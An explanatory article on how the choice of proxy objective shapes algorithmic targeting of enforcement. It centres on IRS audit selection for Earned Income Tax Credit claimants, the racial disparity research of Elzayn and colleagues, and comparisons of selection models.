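# Proxy goals in algorithmic enforcement: how the choice of target shapes audits, inspections and fraud investigations

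## How agencies choose whom to inspect, and what a proxy goal is

Algorithmic enforcement is the use of statistical models or fixed rules to choose whom a government agency will audit, inspect, patrol or investigate. Tax authorities choose returns this way, labour and health departments choose workplaces and restaurants, police forces choose streets, and welfare agencies choose benefit claims that look fraudulent. The rule or model is a targeting system. It ranks people, firms or places, and the agency spends its limited staff time on those near the top.

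To rank cases, a system needs a number for each one. Agencies exist to bring about things like honest tax returns and safe kitchens, which don't come as numbers, but they do record dollars recovered, violations written up and overpayments found. A proxy is a measurable quantity like these that stands in for the agency's purpose. Many proxies serve well enough, since a restaurant with a long list of violations usually is dirtier than one with none. When a proxy diverges from the purpose so much that pursuing the number harms the purpose, it is a case of objective misspecification, a problem that computer scientists also study in the abstract for AI agents.

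Agencies have to choose whom to inspect because they can examine only a small fraction of cases. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025. It closed 497,621 audits that year, according to *Compliance presence*, the enforcement chapter of its annual statistics. That is fewer than two audits per thousand forms, although the two counts don't cover the same returns. Even among people who reported income of $10 million or more for 2021, the IRS examined only 6.6%. Its capacity also changes from year to year. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports, from an inspector general's figures, that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, as its workforce shrank.

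### From purpose to consequence

A targeting system starts from a purpose. Under IRS policy, the purpose of tax audits is to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency. Voluntary compliance means that people report and pay correctly without being forced to. Tax returns don't record this, so the agency must pick an objective, a measurable quantity that the system will maximise or minimise. One candidate is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without altering the tax owed, which TIGTA describes as a key metric of how well the IRS selects returns to audit. A low rate spares honest taxpayers unnecessary audits and saves staff time, but the rate doesn't measure whether people file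 more honestly the following year.

The objective determines the label, which is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. If the aim is a low no-change rate, the label is whether the audit changed the tax, and if the aim is revenue, it is a sum of money. Analysts then assemble training data from past cases, pairing each known label with what the agency knew about the case before examining it. Some systems don't use labels. For example, the IRS has built models that learn how the lines of a return usually relate to one another and flag returns that depart from the pattern. These models use unusualness as the proxy, although an unusual return can be correct.

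The trained model scores each new case, a computer sorts the cases by score, and the agency's budget determines how far down the list it can go. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, simulated IRS selection on real taxpayer records and took the top 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014, or about 1.125 million returns. Their models predicted errors in far more returns than that. So the agency never contacts most of the people whose returns a model marks as probably wrong, and the order of cases at the top matters much more than accuracy across the whole population.

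The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection at the IRS in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. In most cases, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the model supplies a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to act on it. This review can remove cases the model selected but can add almost none, because the reviewer doesn't see the returns that ranked just below the cut-off.

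The effect on the person selected depends on the kind of audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of US tax audits in recent years were correspondence audits, which the IRS conducts by mail, usually on one or a few items of the return. If the audit comes before the refund, the IRS holds the refund until the audit is finished. If it receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the item. The file then shows a changed return whether or not the claim was valid, and a later model may learn from that file.

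### The selection problem

Elzayn and colleagues divide the task of selection into a prediction (which taxpayers have underreported in a way that an audit would uncover?) and a policy decision (what kind of underreporting should the agency pursue?). A little notation keeps the two apart. Number the cases from 1 to N. Let aᵢ equal 1 if the agency examines case i and 0 if it leaves the case alone. Let cᵢ be the cost of examining the case, vᵢ the value of doing so, and K the budget. The agency's problem is then:

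maximise Σ aᵢvᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢcᵢ ≤ K, with each aᵢ in {0, 1}

If every case costs the same, the agency should rank cases by vᵢ and work down the list until the budget runs out. If costs differ, it should rank them by vᵢ divided by cᵢ, the value per unit of cost. Black and colleagues derive this from the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a sack of limited capacity with the most valuable goods and may cut an item to fit. An agency can't conduct part of an audit, but when values are positive, selecting cases in this order loses at most the value of one case compared with the best possible selection.

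The optimisation is easy and works for any vᵢ, but which cases the agency inspects depends on what vᵢ stands for. Suppose a tax office has plenty of returns of three types and wants to know which to audit. The figures below are made up.

| Type of return | Chance of error | Owed if wrong | Hours to audit | Expected tax | Expected tax per hour | Later payments per audit | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
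| A | 80% | $500 | 1 | $400 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| B | 30% | $20,000 | 40 | $6,000 | $150 | $24,000 | $750 |
| C | 50% | $3,000 | 5 | $1,500 | $300 | $1,500 | $600 |

The order in which an office audits types of taxpayer depends on its target. An office that wants its audits to find errors ranks the types by probability, in the order A, C, B. Ranking by expected dollars gives B, C, A. Because auditor time is scarce, the office might instead rank by expected dollars per hour, which restores A, C, B. The last two columns add deterrence, the effect of enforcement on the later behaviour of the people examined and of others. Here each audit of type B leads to $24,000 of extra tax in later years, while type A taxpayers do not change their behaviour, so the order returns to B, C, A.

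Suppose the office has 400 hours and spends them all on one type of audit. It can do 400 audits of type A, which on average find 320 errors and $160,000, or 10 audits of type B, which on average find three errors and $60,000. Type A does better on any ordinary measure, including the no-change rate, which is 20% for type A and 70% for type B. But when later payments are counted, type B brings in $300,000 in all, while type A still brings in $160,000. The no-change rate is also a poor guide to the burden on honest people, because the 400 audits of type A examine 80 taxpayers with correct returns and the 10 audits of type B examine seven.

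The result depends on later payments, which the office would find very hard to measure. Type B overtakes type A only if each audit brings in more than $10,000 of later payments, and it overtakes type C only above $18,000. An office with no estimate of these payments can't tell whether they exceed either threshold, and leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero.

The same goes for any other aim that the office omits. Black and colleagues define the audit problem as recovering as much underreported tax as possible, but note that in practice the IRS has to balance revenue, deterrence, taxpayer burden and the reduction of improper payments. An objective that covered all of these would be a weighted sum, and the office can't derive the weights from data. Their cost term, cᵢ, also reflects a choice, because it includes examiner time at examiner wages but leaves out the hours that taxpayers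 spend finding documents.

Later payments are hard to measure for a reason that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, make precise. Let Y be some outcome, X₀ the action a policymaker can take, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct payoff of acting, and its size depends on Y, so the policymaker needs to predict Y. The paper's example is carrying an umbrella, which is useful only if it rains and has no effect on the rain. The product on the right is the payoff from changing Y, and estimating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. The paper's example here is a rain dance, which is worth doing only if dancing brings rain.

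Kleinberg and colleagues list the targeting of health inspections among the umbrella problems. This seems right for a violation that already exists, because an inspection can't change whether it happened. But agencies also inspect to change how kitchens are run in the future, and that part of an inspection's value is causal. A model trained on past audit results can estimate the $6,000 in the example. Estimating the $24,000 requires following people for years after an audit and comparing them with similar people who weren't audited.

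### What the case files leave out

An agency learns the outcome only for the cases it chose to examine, which is known as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge lets the defendant go. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a framework for proxy labels, gives an example closer to inspection, in which child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they chose to investigate.

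A bigger sample of the same kind doesn't help, because the examined cases differ from the rest, possibly in ways the data don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the decision maker, such as a judge, observes things that the recorded variables leave out. A released defendant who looks dangerous on paper may have said something reassuring in court, and other defendants' paper records are then a poor guide to what they would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same censoring well beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

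Selective labels also make it harder to test a replacement model. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) locates the core of the problem in the test data, which come from the decision system that the agency wants to improve. If a new model gives a high rank to a return that nobody audited, the agency can't count it as a hit or a miss. This problem is in some tension with TIGTA's recommendation that the IRS feed examination results back into the models that now run without them. Doing so would tie the scores to real outcomes, but unless the agency corrects for selection, it would also tie them to its past choices of what to examine.

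Random audits, which examine cases drawn by lot, are the standard remedy. Together they show how common violations are among everyone, including people whom no model would pick. The IRS runs a programme of random audits that checks each return almost line by line. It supplied nearly 72,000 audits for 2010 to 2014, which Black and colleagues and Elzayn and colleagues both used to test selection rules that the agency had never tried. Random audits are expensive and fall on people who have given no cause for suspicion, and they made up only about 2% of audited returns for 2014. Black and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that the random audits understate evasion by high earners, so even a perfectly drawn sample misses violations that auditors fail to detect.

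Without random audits, an agency risks a feedback loop, in which a system's choices produce the data used to justify the same choices later. If 30% of shops in each of two districts break the rules, and inspectors make 90 visits in the north and 10 in the south, they would record about 27 violations in the north and three in the south. A system that assigns visits in proportion to recorded violations would then send 90% of them north again, and the next year's records would look the same. Using violations per visit would fix this simple case, but an agency can't calculate that rate for a district it never visits. IRS officials described to GAO a related problem that a shrinking agency may face. Fewer audits produce less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to train new models reliably or to retrain old ones when tax law changes.

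People subject to enforcement also adapt. A strategic response is a change in behaviour that avoids selection or detection without delivering the compliance the agency wants. If people learn that claims above $10,000 trigger an audit, someone with a false claim for $12,000 can file for $9,900 instead. The agency then sees fewer suspicious claims, and the rule looks successful by that measure. The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential, and when it shared them with Elzayn and colleagues, its policy barred them from publishing anything that would let taxpayers manipulate their audit risk. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the rules. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest exploring what they call the game theory of enforcement by studying how people's behaviour shifts when regulators or police change their targeting algorithms.

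### A wrong objective and three other faults

Critics of a targeting system often say the algorithm is flawed, which can mean at least four things, each requiring a different fix.

In a case of inaccurate prediction, the agency has chosen the right target but the model is bad at finding it. GAO found an example in 2020, when it examined how the IRS selects the returns of tax-exempt organisations for examination. Of the returns that a scoring model selected and examiners checked, 87% led to a change, but the model did no better than earlier selection methods, and returns with higher scores were no more likely to lead to a change. Better modelling might fix this kind of fault, but a different objective would not.

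Bad data is a fault in a model's inputs. GAO reported in 2024 that the Dependent Database, an automated system that flags returns for risk of noncompliance, contained some risk scores that vary by sex and that the IRS had not updated since 2001. Families and tax law have changed since then. Records can also be wrong, as when a computer attaches one person's wages to another person's claim.

A rule for choosing whom to audit can be unlawful even if its data are correct, its predictions are accurate and its goal is the right one. Suppose the invented tax office finds that adding taxpayers' religion to its model raises the share of audits that find an error, but the country's law forbids using religion. The office has to stop using it, however much it improves the model's accuracy.

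The remaining problem is the wrong objective, which a thought experiment can help identify. An oracle is an imaginary selection rule that knows the true outcome of every case. Black and colleagues use as a benchmark an oracle that selects taxpayers in order of how much tax they actually understated. Replacing the model with an oracle would remove any harm caused by the model or its data, so any harm that remained would come from the objective the agency chose.

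If the invented tax office had an oracle that identified every return with an error, and used it to find as many errors as possible in 400 hours, it would audit 400 returns of type A, all of them wrong. It would recover $200,000 with a no-change rate of zero, and no honest taxpayer would go through an audit. An office that spent the same hours on type B with an ordinary, fallible model would recover $100,000 more, despite a no-change rate of 70%. If the purpose is tax paid now and later, predicting errors perfectly doesn't make up for choosing the wrong target. An oracle that ranked returns by understated tax, as in the benchmark of Black and colleagues, wouldn't help with deterrence either.

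Real systems can have several of these faults at once, and the faults can be hard to tell apart. For example, an agency trying to find invalid claims has bad data if it records every unanswered letter as an invalid claim. But if it counts the money it withholds as a success whether or not the claim was valid, its objective is wrong, and better data won't help. Distinguishing the two faults requires evidence about outcomes that the agency may never have collected. In 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its AI models select better than the methods they replaced, or whether they achieve their intended objectives. The IRS agreed to plan how to measure this, subject to staffing and to new Treasury guidance on AI.

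## Tax audits of low-income credit claimants in the United States

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a payment that the US government makes through the tax system to people who work for low pay. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year, which makes it the country's largest cash safety-net programme. As earnings rise, the credit grows, levels off and then shrinks to zero. In 2014, the year that Elzayn and colleagues study most closely, the maximum credit was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays out the difference. Many low earners owe no income tax and receive the whole credit as a refund.

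Claimants assess their own eligibility when they file, and no caseworker checks it beforehand. To count towards the credit, a child must be related to the claimant in one of several listed ways, live with the claimant for more than half the year and generally be under 19, or under 24 if a student. These rules are easy to apply for a married couple with children at home, but harder when parents live apart or a grandmother is raising the child. The rules also bar people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support that child. Estimates of the share of EITC money paid in error are around 25%.

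For 2014, the IRS audited about 1.45% of returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and 0.31% of all others. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high rate to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

### How the Dependent Database picks a return

About three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014 came from the Dependent Database, which the agency introduced in 2001. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) explains that staff first decide how many audits of each type to conduct each month. They can set their planning tool to favour the money an audit protects, a low no-change rate, a short audit or a high rate of response from taxpayers. In recent years the IRS has prioritised the money protected, although officials told GAO that different weights tend to produce similar plans.

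The database then tests each return against a set of rules, some of which use outside records. These records include a federal registry of child support orders and custody, and Kidlink, which connects children's Social Security numbers with those of their parents. The system flags a return if these records contradict the claim, and is less likely to flag it if they seem to confirm the claim. Kidlink lists only parents, so it can't confirm an aunt's or a grandfather's claim, and it generally leaves out children born before 1998. The IRS concluded in 2011 that the custody registry was not reliable enough to justify denying a claim without an audit, but it still uses the registry to decide whom to audit before paying a refund.

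A scoring model ranks the flagged returns. The model used from 2009 until 2024, which analysts had built from past audits, predicted whether a new audit would change the return. It had 44 rules that pointed to a change, each with a confidence value. A return's score combined the total confidence of the rules it triggered with the number of those rules. GAO noticed that a return could trigger every rule that another return triggered, plus more, and still get a lower score. An average behaves this way, since adding a rule with a confidence of 0.5 to one with 0.9 lowers the mean to 0.7. The computer selected returns from the top of the ranking until it had filled the planned workload, and no examiner reviewed the selection.

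A claimant usually learns of an audit from a letter, four to eight weeks after filing, which asks for documents such as a birth certificate or school records within 30 days. About two-thirds of EITC audits for 2014 began before the IRS paid the refund, so it froze the money. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) reports an average income between $14,000 and $17,000 and an average refund between $4,500 and $5,700 in its sample of single filers and heads of household, so the freeze held back roughly a third of a year's income. If the claimant never replies, the audit lasts about six months. Anyone who loses the credit must file an additional form to claim it again, and the IRS can ban a claimant for two years if it finds reckless disregard of the rules.

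### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so for a long time nobody could directly measure whether these audits fell more on one racial group than another. Elzayn and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS or the Treasury, used about 148 million returns for 2014, the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed, and the about 72,000 random audits mentioned earlier.

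The team estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, using first-name data from mortgage applications and census data for the other two. The method combines the three using Bayes' rule and assumes that they are independent of one another among people of the same race. That assumption is probably false, because families pass on names and often live near one another, so the team checked the estimates against voter records that state race for about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers. The estimates agreed fairly well with the recorded race.

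A probability is still not a race, and the obvious ways of turning one into an audit gap give biased answers. Let Y equal 1 if the IRS audits a return and 0 if not, let B equal 1 if the filer is Black, and let b be the estimated probability that B equals 1. The true gap D is the audit rate of Black taxpayers minus that of everyone else. One estimate, Dₚ, weights people by their probabilities, so that someone with b = 0.6 counts as six-tenths of a Black taxpayer and four-tenths of a non-Black one. Another, Dₗ, fits a straight line through audit rates at different values of b and reads off the difference between b = 0 and b = 1. If the probabilities are accurate, then in a large sample:

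Dₚ = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Dₗ = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first equation is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black (b), the IRS audits Black people more often. Weighting then mixes the two groups and understates the gap. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, audit rates rise with b. This could happen because people with distinctively Black names in mostly Black neighbourhoods tend to be poorer, and the IRS audits poorer people more in some income ranges. The straight-line estimate then overstates the gap. Both covariances were positive in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

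The lower estimate of the gap in audit rates is 0.81 percentage points, with rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The upper estimate is 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 and with other ways of estimating race. The main weakness is that the bounds depend on North Carolina voters resembling taxpayers elsewhere, but matched voter records from six other states gave similar covariances.

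Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, which would produce a racial gap in audit rates even if the IRS treated all claimants alike. In the paper's main calculation, this explains about a fifth of the gap. Another 70% to 73% arises among claimants, because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. GAO puts this share at 78%, citing an earlier version of the paper, and other methods of dividing up the gap put it anywhere from 32% to 83%. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, where the audit rate for Black men was more than four percentage points higher.

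### The same number of audits under different objectives

The researchers are confident that the IRS was not treating identical returns differently by race, because the selection of EITC returns is largely automatic and race is not an input. Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but this doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers grouped claimants by the amount they had underreported, the IRS had audited Black claimants at a higher rate in every group.

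They then simulated other ways of choosing which returns to audit, using the random audits to avoid the selective labels problem. Each simulation ranked the EITC returns in this sample by some quantity and selected the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate. Two of the rankings were oracles that used the true errors, and two used the predictions of a machine-learning model trained on much the same information that the IRS has. The audit rates below use the probability-weighted method.

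| How the IRS would rank EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average tax underreported | Returns with an ineligible dependent | Returns hiding business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – | – |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27% | 86% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 4% | 84% |
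| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 80% | 27% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33% | 31% |

Total underreporting counts all the tax that a return leaves out, whatever the cause, while credit overclaims count only the excess claimed in the EITC and two other refundable credits. Selecting audits by total underreporting instead of credit overclaims reverses the racial gap, whether the rankings use perfect knowledge or predictions. Under the total-underreporting rankings, non-Black claimants are audited at more than twice the rate of Black claimants.

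The reason is the kinds of error people make. Among EITC claimants in the random audits, examiners disallowed at least one dependent on about 27% of Black taxpayers' returns and 16% of others'. The paper doesn't investigate the cause of this difference, but it mentions a possible explanation in lower marriage rates among Black Americans together with rules that fit unmarried households badly. Disallowing a dependent can eliminate several credits at once, so a system that searches for credit overclaims selects many of these returns.

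The claimants who owe the most missing tax are people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the EITC. Part of what they owe is an overclaimed credit, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars, but there is no cap on the tax they owe on hidden income. They are disproportionately non-Black. About 2% of non-Black claimants were in the top tenth of those who hid business income, compared with about 1% of Black claimants, and the difference was greater at the very top. A system that ranks returns by overclaimed credits alone counts only a fraction of what these people owe, so it ranks them lower.

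The IRS keeps its algorithm confidential, so the evidence that the algorithm's objective caused the gap is indirect, though I think it is strong. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated model that predicts credit overclaims also comes close to the real audit rates for both groups, and real audits correlate strongly with its predictions. The match isn't exact, because the old scoring model predicted whether a return would change rather than by how much, but the study found no evidence that this choice drives the disparity.

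### How much of the gap is prediction error

In the 2014 audits, the audit rate for Black claimants was 1.96 percentage points higher than for others. A credit oracle, which knows every credit overclaim, would have left a gap of 1.08 points, so perfect prediction of the same target would have removed a little under half of the disparity. Changing the target as well, with an oracle that ranks by total tax, would have reversed the gap, making the rate for Black claimants 0.89 points lower than for others.

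The simulated credit model produced a gap of 1.75 points, about 60% wider than the oracle's, which suggests that errors in predicting overclaims fall unevenly by race. Elzayn and colleagues also found uneven errors in a risk measure that the IRS used to judge whether someone had wrongly claimed a child. Birth records are one likely source of these errors. Fathers' details were missing much more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns, while mothers' details were missing at about the same rate for both groups. Matching a father to a child's birth record makes a flag less likely, but no match is possible when his name is missing. This is consistent with the especially wide gap among unmarried men with dependents.

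This part of the problem comes from bad data. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the IRS and the Social Security Administration filled in many of the missing parents' Social Security numbers, particularly for mothers. Gaps remain common for fathers, especially Black and Hispanic fathers compared with white fathers.

### The cost of changing the objective, and the case for keeping it

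An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, while an audit of any other EITC return costs $23.09. If the agency kept the number of audits the same but ranked returns by total underreporting, the share of selected returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit would rise from about $33 to about $345.

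Elzayn and colleagues point out that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost. On the averages for the two prediction models, each audit would find about $4,200 more and cost about $310 more, which is a good argument for a larger budget. With a fixed budget, however, the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits, and each would have to find around $60,000 to match the total from the cheaper ones. Elzayn and colleagues accept that a change would probably mean fewer EITC audits in the short term. They also tested a compromise that kept the share of business returns at its current level and changed the ranking only within that limit. It selected more Black claimants than the unrestricted total-tax ranking, but the disparity was still smaller than in actual audits.

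The IRS has reasons besides cost to prioritise credits. Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, and IRS officials told GAO that they must send the White House budget office a yearly plan with targets for reducing them. Audits have been part of that plan. The budget office lists the EITC among its high-priority programmes for improper payments. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the error rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025.

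If the IRS stops a refund before paying it, it has nothing to recover, whereas a bill for hidden business income may lead to an appeal or an unpaid debt. The simulations count the tax that examiners recommend, before appeals and collection, so they may overstate what the total-tax objective would bring in. However, Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress has not told the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other noncompliance. The law effectively requires a minimum number of random audits to measure EITC errors, but they note that it lets the agency change how many ordinary audits it conducts.

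### What the audits do to claimants

The argument for stopping refunds early assumes that most claims the IRS disallows are invalid. Guyton and colleagues, all of whom worked at the IRS or the Treasury during the research, studied what happens during and after these audits. Among returns from 2008 to 2015 that the IRS had flagged and scored, they compared about 510,000 that it audited by mail with about 980,000 that it did not audit. Selection is partly random, so returns with similar scores could end up in either group. The researchers reweighted the data to make the two groups alike and followed the taxpayers for up to seven years.

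The IRS disallowed the whole credit in more than 90% of the audits. In slightly more than half of all audits, it did so because the audit letter never arrived or the claimant didn't answer it. The claimant signed to agree that the credit was wrong in about 15% of audits, and the IRS allowed the credit in full in 8% or 9%. In the remaining audits, the claimant generally sent something, but not enough to satisfy the IRS, and never signed the final report.

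The audit lowered the share of people claiming the EITC a year later by about 30 percentage points, compared with a claim rate of roughly 65% in the comparison group. Some people stopped filing returns altogether. Filing fell by 22 points among the self-employed and 15 points among wage earners, including some who could have got back tax their employers had withheld. Over seven years, the self-employed lost an average of $5,200 in refunds and wage earners lost an average of $7,000. In some families another taxpayer began to claim the child, which offset about a third of the fall in EITC claims.

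Much of this decline is the deterrence the IRS wants if the original claims were invalid, but if they were valid, the audits drove eligible families away from a benefit Congress meant them to have. The study can't establish how many people are in each group. One sign of harm is that claims also fell, by seven to nine percentage points, among people whose credit the IRS had allowed in full. This evidence is weak because the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between people with different audit results, and because in the wider set of all such audits, claims barely fell among the self-employed and rose among wage earners. The claimants with the highest estimated chance of an audit were the most likely to go on claiming, so the audits seem to have had the least effect where the IRS expected the most noncompliance.

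Because the IRS counts an unanswered pre-refund audit as a changed return, a lack of response also lowers the no-change rate. In the sample studied by Guyton and colleagues, the IRS allowed the full credit in 8% or 9% of all audits, but in 16% to 19% of those where the letter was delivered and the taxpayer answered. GAO warned that planning from such results could lead the IRS to select people who are unlikely to answer rather than its intended targets, people who have made errors. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

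IRS officials replied to GAO that earlier research did not indicate that many people who fail to respond to audits are eligible for the credit, and that the agency's estimates suggest nonresponse inflates measured noncompliance by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. Both points may be right, but the officials also conceded that people who don't engage with the agency are hard to study and that some of them are probably eligible.

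### The IRS response

The first version of the Stanford-led study appeared in January 2023. That May the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, acknowledged racial disparities in the selection of EITC returns. In September he wrote to members of Congress that the IRS would conduct fewer mail audits of refundable credits, change how it selected them, and put more effort into outreach and pursuing dishonest tax preparers. He said early tests suggested the new selection methods could raise the return on audits while reducing disparities.

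TIGTA found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a drop of 53%. Over the same period, its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The drop in EITC audits spared many claimants a frozen refund, but doing fewer audits doesn't by itself change which claimants rank highest for selection. If the IRS had halved the 2014 audit rates for all claimants, the rates would have been 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for others, the same ratio as before.

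In 2024 the IRS replaced the old scoring model with one that uses newer machine-learning methods. In tests, the new model selected largely different returns, and a smaller share of its audits ended with no change to the return. It also selected a high share of cases that closed because the claimant sent no reply or too little evidence. GAO therefore cautioned that the model might still reflect bias, since some of its apparent accuracy could come from selecting people who don't answer letters.

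In an April 2024 report, GAO made six recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. GAO asked the IRS to calculate the no-change rate with and without these unanswered or poorly documented cases, and to judge its selection system by other measures too, such as the revenue it protects. It also asked the IRS to check the reliability of the custody and birth records and to write guidance on testing for demographic bias.

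Two pilots went further. One is a machine-learning model that would be an alternative to the Dependent Database for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. It might reduce the errors that come from old rules and poor records, but its objective is much the same. The other pilot began in August 2024 and follows the Stanford-led proposal more closely. It selects EITC and other refundable-credit returns for audits of business expenses. These audits are done only by mail, which keeps the cost down. But the largest sums in the simulations came from income that people had left off their returns, and Elzayn and colleagues note that mail audits are better suited to checking deductions. A disappointing result would therefore be weak evidence against the full proposal. The IRS expected preliminary findings from the business-expense pilot in June 2025, and findings from the machine-learning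 pilot about a year after its planned start in fiscal 2025.

When TIGTA reviewed these efforts in May 2025, the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It planned to wait until most audits had closed, estimate the race of those audited and compare the results with earlier studies, but had not decided how to use the findings. Officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit regardless of their demographic characteristics. The 2014 audits did not meet this standard, since Elzayn and colleagues found a racial gap both among claimants with similar total underreporting and among those with similar credit overclaims. The IRS could base a target for the new models on the same comparison. It agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

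Changing the objective has since become harder. In March 2025 IRS officials told GAO that the agency had disbanded the office leading its modernisation and was deciding which projects to continue. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audits of business income need experienced examiners, while an unanswered letter about a dependent takes very little staff time, so a smaller workforce and a rising improper-payment rate both favour the old priority. Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, with middle earners the least likely to face one.

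## Ranking tax audits by probability, dollars or return on cost

Audits of credit claimants are part of a wider mismatch between whom the IRS audits and who underpays. In 2014, the IRS audited people with the lowest reported incomes at a higher rate than anyone else earning up to $1 million, except those earning very close to $1 million. Yet in the random audits from 2010 to 2014, the share of returns that understated tax by at least $200 rose fairly steadily with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth by income. Black and colleagues tested how much this mismatch depends on what a selection model predicts. They trained several models on the same random audits, used each to select the same number of returns, and compared the results.

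### The same number of audits, ranked by chance of error or by amount

The researchers used about three-quarters of the 71,900 random audits to build the models and kept the rest for testing, then scaled the results up to the whole population. Each model ranked taxpayers and selected the top 1.125 million or so. Let δ be the tax a return understates and X the information on the return. A classification model ranks returns by the chance of an error:

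π = Pr(δ > $200 | X)

A regression model ranks them by the expected size of the error:

E[δ | X]

The expected error on a tax return is roughly π, the probability that the return contains an error, multiplied by the average error on returns that contain one. A classification model estimates only π, so it counts a $300 slip and a $300,000 omission as equally good finds.

Linear discriminant analysis, the simplest method in the comparison, scores a return by adding up weighted items from it, much as the IRS's traditional selection formula does. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts returns through a series of yes-or-no questions. This method can therefore detect combinations of items that a weighted sum misses.

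| Model | What it ranks by | Tax found per year | No-change rate | Cost of examiners' time | Overlap with the oracle's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | 9% |
| Random forest classifier | Chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | Under 1% |
| Random forest regression | Expected amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | 23% |
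| Oracle | True amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion | 100% |

The random forest classifier was much better than linear discriminant analysis at the task it was trained for, with only 3.5% of its audits finding no substantial error. But it found half as much tax and selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. A second flexible classifier, which used gradient boosting, also had a low no-change rate (4.2%), found $4.05 billion and largely avoided the top fifth.

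Black and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to predict on low-income returns. If so, a more accurate classifier can lead an agency that audits very few people to find less money. Suppose the agency can audit ten people. Each of 1,000 high earners has a 60% chance of an error worth $20,000. Among 1,000 low earners, ten have a 97% chance of an error worth $2,000 and the rest have a 30% chance. A crude classifier that uses only each group's average error rate would select ten high earners, and the audits would find $120,000 on average, with a no-change rate of 40%. A more accurate classifier would select the ten low earners with a 97% chance of an error, which would cut the no-change rate to 3% but find only $19,400 on average.

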